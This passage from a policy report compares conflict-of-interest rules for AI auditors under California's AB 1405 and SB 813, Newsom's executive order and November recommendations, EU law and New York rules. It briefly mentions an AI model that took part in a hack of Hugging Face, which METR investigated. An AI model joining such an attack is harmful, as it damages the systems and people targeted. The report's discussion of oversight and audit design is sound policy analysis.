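Licensed accountants must register, but the law treats them as meeting its independence and reporting rules if they follow California's accountancy law, their profession's code of conduct and its standards for this type of work. The California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints against them and reports its findings to the agency. This arrangement makes sense because accountants already have detailed independence rules and a regulator that can discipline them. But two firms bidding for the same audit may follow different rules on the same potential conflict of interest, and the board has far more experience with financial accounts than with AI models. A client comparing bids should ask each firm which rules it follows.

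### An earlier team under Californian law

The worked example in the section on disqualifying ties has four proposed auditors for a developer's safety policy. AB 1405 would be less strict about several of them than the financial auditing rules borrowed in that section.

The former employee, who left eight months ago and still owns shares, is barred for another four months if the old job involved the safety policy. Otherwise, the 12-month rule does not apply, and only the general duties could prevent this person from taking part. The index-fund holder can stay on the audit. The former adviser disqualifies the whole firm if the firm gave the advice. If the adviser gave it as an independent consultant before joining, no specific rule applies, although judging one's own advice ought to fail the general test. The fourth person, who is negotiating a job with the developer, has to give up either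 the audit or the talks.

By the fairest count, the firm also drew 26.7% of its income from the developer. AB 1405 sets no threshold for this share, so it is debatable whether such dependence "would reasonably be expected" to impair objectivity. A vetter can treat the law as a minimum and keep the stricter limits.

### Designation under SB 813

SB 813 adds a voluntary credential on top of registration. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes it as a flexible framework that takes effect on 1 January. The Government Operations Agency must publish application requirements, designation criteria, and procedures for suspending or ending a designation by the start of 2028.

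The agency must consider at least four things about an applicant: whether it can assess AI risks and choose suitable measures for them, whether it has enough technical experts, how it manages conflicts of interest, and whether it is independent of the companies it assesses. The enacted text, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), allows an independent verification organization (IVO) to take payment from a company it assesses "at reasonable market rates" but bans any payment that depends on the results. The agency also considers whether the IVO is free of "operational or management dependence" on the company.

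How the agency interprets that phrase could matter more than the fee rule. METR takes no fees, but The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reported that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face hack used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI, the company it was investigating. METR spent the credits on a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. An evaluator that could not do its work without a developer's free credits looks operationally dependent on that developer. But a strict interpretation might exclude some of the most experienced evaluators while admitting consultancies that charge full price. A reasonable criterion would be whether the evaluator could finish the assessment if the developer withdrew its support halfway through.

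The law is also unclear on whether an organization that only does evaluations can become an IVO. It defines an IVO as a kind of AI auditor, and an AI auditor as someone who conducts covered audits. But an IVO can register without conducting audits of compliance with state law. That provision suggests that the legislature wanted evaluators to qualify, and the agency will have to make this explicit in its criteria.

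Each IVO must report to the agency and the legislature once a year, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation. The report covers its methods, any changes to its application, and any changes in governance or "sources of funding" that bear on its independence. This is the only routine disclosure of funding that either law requires, but an investment made just after one report might not appear for almost a year. And if an existing client's share of the IVO's income grew from 10% to 60%, the IVO could argue that its sources had not changed. The criteria should require percentages and prompt notice of large changes.

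Developers will have some influence over these criteria because the agency must convene working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies as well as AI safety experts. Engineers know which tests are feasible, and rivals may check one another's lobbying, but the companies share an interest in lenient assessors. The engineers could advise only on technical methods and leave the conflict rules to people whose employers will never be assessed by an independent verification organization (IVO), though SB 813 does not require this.

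### What an audit is worth in court

The legal effect of an audit shrank as SB 813 passed through the legislature. The first version gave a developer a defence against claims for injury or property damage if an approved private body had certified its model. A later version created a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to rebut. Under the enacted law, the fact that an audit followed one of the state's identified standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm.

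Suppose a certified model helps a criminal empty a customer's bank account. Under the first version, the certificate could have defeated the customer's claim. Under the second, the customer would have had to prove carelessness despite the certificate. Under the enacted law, the court can weigh the audit with the other evidence, presumably including who paid for it and what ties the auditor had.

This should reduce the pressure on auditors. A certificate that blocks lawsuits could be worth billions to a developer, which would give the developer a strong reason to find a lenient certifier. A certificate that only counts as evidence is worth less, especially if the other side can show that the auditor was compromised. An audit could also hurt a developer that ignored its warnings. However, the change gives developers less reason to volunteer for audits. A law-firm summary on Mondaq says an audit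 may give companies some protection if they are sued, but acknowledges that the exact meaning of the phrase is unclear.

### The executive order and the disputed date

On 18 September, nine days after signing the laws, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26 to speed up their implementation. It moves the deadline for the IVO criteria from January 2028 to 1 May 2027.

The Mondaq summary gives two deadlines for the auditor register, 1 May 2027 in its main text and 1 December 2027 in its list of deadlines. December is much more likely. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026) also reports that the order requires key work on the register by 1 December 2027. The deadline for the IVO criteria is 1 May 2027, so the May date in the summary is probably a mix-up of the two deadlines. An auditor that wants to register early should still confirm the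 date with the agency.

An executive order can make an agency work faster, but it does not change the date in the statute, so the ban on covered audits by unregistered auditors still begins in January 2029. Registration will probably be open but voluntary for about a year before that, and a client could reasonably ask during that time why an auditor had not yet registered.

### The November recommendations

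The order also called for advice by 16 November on stronger laws. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) lists the questions, including whether to place independent monitors inside AI developers and whether to require outside checks of their safety frameworks and risk reports.

Newsom published the recommendations on 18 November. Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich advised on them as outside experts. The accompanying announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), calls for the state to set baseline standards and for independent testing to be compulsory while developers train, build and deploy their models. Compulsory testing would reverse the choice in SB 813 to leave audits voluntary.

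CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes three proposals that bear directly on conflicts of interest:

- **Licences.** The state would license IVOs and could revoke the licence of one that lacked independence or expertise.
- **Assignment.** The state would consider having officials assign evaluations, so that developers no longer hired their own auditors.
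- **A surcharge.** Developers would pay an extra charge on their audit fees to fund CalCompute, a planned public computing service.

Assigning auditors to developers would do the most good. METR's Rif Saurous told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers, and licensing alone would leave that pressure in place. Unfortunately, the report recommends licensing outright but only asks the state to consider assignment. That preference is not surprising, since Hadfield has long argued for licensed private regulators, but such an intellectual commitment is very different from a financial tie.

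A developer that spent less on its audit would pay less surcharge, and one whose assessor worked for free would pay none. The surcharge would therefore slightly reward cheap audits and payment in kind, such as free credits. A charge based on the developer's size would raise the same money without that effect.

None of this is law yet. According to CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026), Newsom said on 1 December that four legislators had drafted bills based on the 85-page report. He said another executive order would follow within about a week so that agencies could prepare for laws he expected to pass. All bills from the old session lapsed on 30 November. The legislative specialist Chris Micheli told KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026) that a special session in December was unlikely,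 because the new legislature meets only briefly on 7 December before a recess until 4 January. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office on 4 January, has promised to put independent verification into law.

### The industry's objections

The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed the 2025 version of AB 1405. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, the alliance argued that AI auditing was too immature because it lacked comprehensive audit standards, a robust framework for auditors' professional conduct and enough resources to do the work. The alliance mainly worried about laws that would force private companies to undergo audits, and it preferred impact assessments.

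Supporters thought the field's immaturity was a reason to act. TechEquity Action, an advocacy group, replied that a new field needs structure and standards to grow. Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, argued that companies facing new risk-assessment rules would struggle to find qualified auditors, and that a public register would help those that had never hired one.

The supporters have the better argument about AB 1405. If auditors have no framework for professional conduct, a law that bans self-review and job-seeking during an audit begins to supply one. Impact assessments would not solve the problem if a company assessed its own system, because it would be reviewing its own work. The alliance has a stronger argument about technical standards. AB 1405 tells auditors to follow widely recognised standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available", which implies that sometimes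 there are none. An auditor can satisfy every conflict rule and still have no agreed way to judge a model. This is a good reason to phase in compulsory audits, but it does not justify letting auditors with conflicts of interest work in the meantime.

A group of technology associations also argued that whistleblower protections for auditors' employees were unnecessary because existing law already covered employees who report wrongdoing, and that overlapping rules might confuse them. The legislature kept the protections, which seems right because the scheme relies so much on complaints.

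### The European Union

EU law has separate rules for three kinds of assessor. The AI Act uses "notified bodies", organisations that national authorities approve to check certain high-risk AI systems before sale. Article 31 requires a notified body to be independent of the system's provider, the provider's competitors, and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. The body, its senior managers and its assessment staff may not be directly involved in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems. They also may not do other work that could compromise their judgement, particularly consultancy.

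This goes further than California's rules because it covers ties to competitors as well as to the client, but it applies to few assessments. Providers of most high-risk systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as hiring, can check their own compliance, and notified bodies do not assess general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the main duties for high-risk systems. The start date would move from August 2026 to as late as December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to as late as August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Anyone planning an assessment should check the Act's current text for the applicable date.

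For the most capable general-purpose models, the EU has a voluntary Code of Practice that developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to have qualified, independent outside evaluators test for systemic risks. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they searched early and found nobody suitable. The Code is more precise about evaluators' expertise, security and confidentiality than about their financial interests or past jobs, so developers have much freedom to decide who counts as independent. The exception for a failed search also gives developers little reason to look hard, although those who use it must allow for the extra uncertainty when they judge the risk.

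The Digital Services Act has the EU's most precise conflict rules for technology auditors. It covers very large online platforms and search engines, including some that belong to Google, Meta and Microsoft, and it requires an independent audit every year at the company's expense. Under Article 37, the audit firm:

- may not have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to sell any in the 12 months after it
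- may not audit the same company under this law for more than ten consecutive years
- may not charge a fee that depends on the result.

The European ban on later consulting addresses a risk that AB 1405 does not. Under the Californian law, a firm could approve a developer's controls in June and win a large contract to redesign them in July. It would then be barred from auditing the new controls, but it would have had the contract in mind while writing its report. The European audit report must also include a declaration of interests, and the company must publish the report, with confidential parts removed, within about three months of receiving it. California could adopt the declaration and publication requirements without making the audits harder.

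These audits cover the duties of online platforms, not the safety of AI models in general. Where the law does not apply, a vetter can still write the same rules into a contract with an AI assessor.

### New York

New York City's Local Law 144 is much narrower. An employer that uses certain automated tools to choose between job candidates or employees must have had an independent auditor test the tool for bias within the past year. Under the city's rules, an auditor is not independent if it has helped to use, develop or distribute the tool. During the audit, it also may not have an employment relationship with the employer or the tool's vendor, or a direct or material indirect financial interest in either.

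These rules are short enough for a small employer to apply, and they cover the vendor as well as the customer. That makes them a useful example for AI-safety audits, where the company commissioning the audit may be using another company's model. But the rules don't require a waiting period before or after the audit.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, covers large developers' safety policies and incident reports. Amendments brought it closer to California's SB 53. It appears to contain no comparable independence rules for the assessors that developers hire.

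### How the rules compare

| | Ownership and other interests | Changing jobs | Consulting | Fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB 1405, California | No interest that would reasonably be expected to impair objectivity | 12 months for staff who worked on the subject; no job-seeking during the audit | No auditing of one's own work | Reasonable pay allowed |
| SB 813, California | No operational or management dependence on the client | No fixed period | Left to safeguards and the agency's criteria | Market rates allowed; contingent fees banned |
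| AI Act, notified bodies | Independent of the provider, its competitors and others with an economic interest | No fixed period | Banned where it could compromise judgement | No specific limit |
| Digital Services Act, Article 37 | No conflict of interest with the company or its affiliates | No fixed period for staff; the firm must leave after ten years | None on audited matters for 12 months before and after | Contingent fees banned |
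| Local Law 144, New York City | No direct or material indirect financial interest during the audit | No employment relationship during the audit | No part in using, developing or distributing the tool | No specific limit |

An assessor that works in several jurisdictions could adopt the strictest rule in each column as its standard policy, which would be simpler than changing its rules for every client. None of these laws caps the share of an auditor's income that can come from one company, so the assessor would still need to take that limit from another source.
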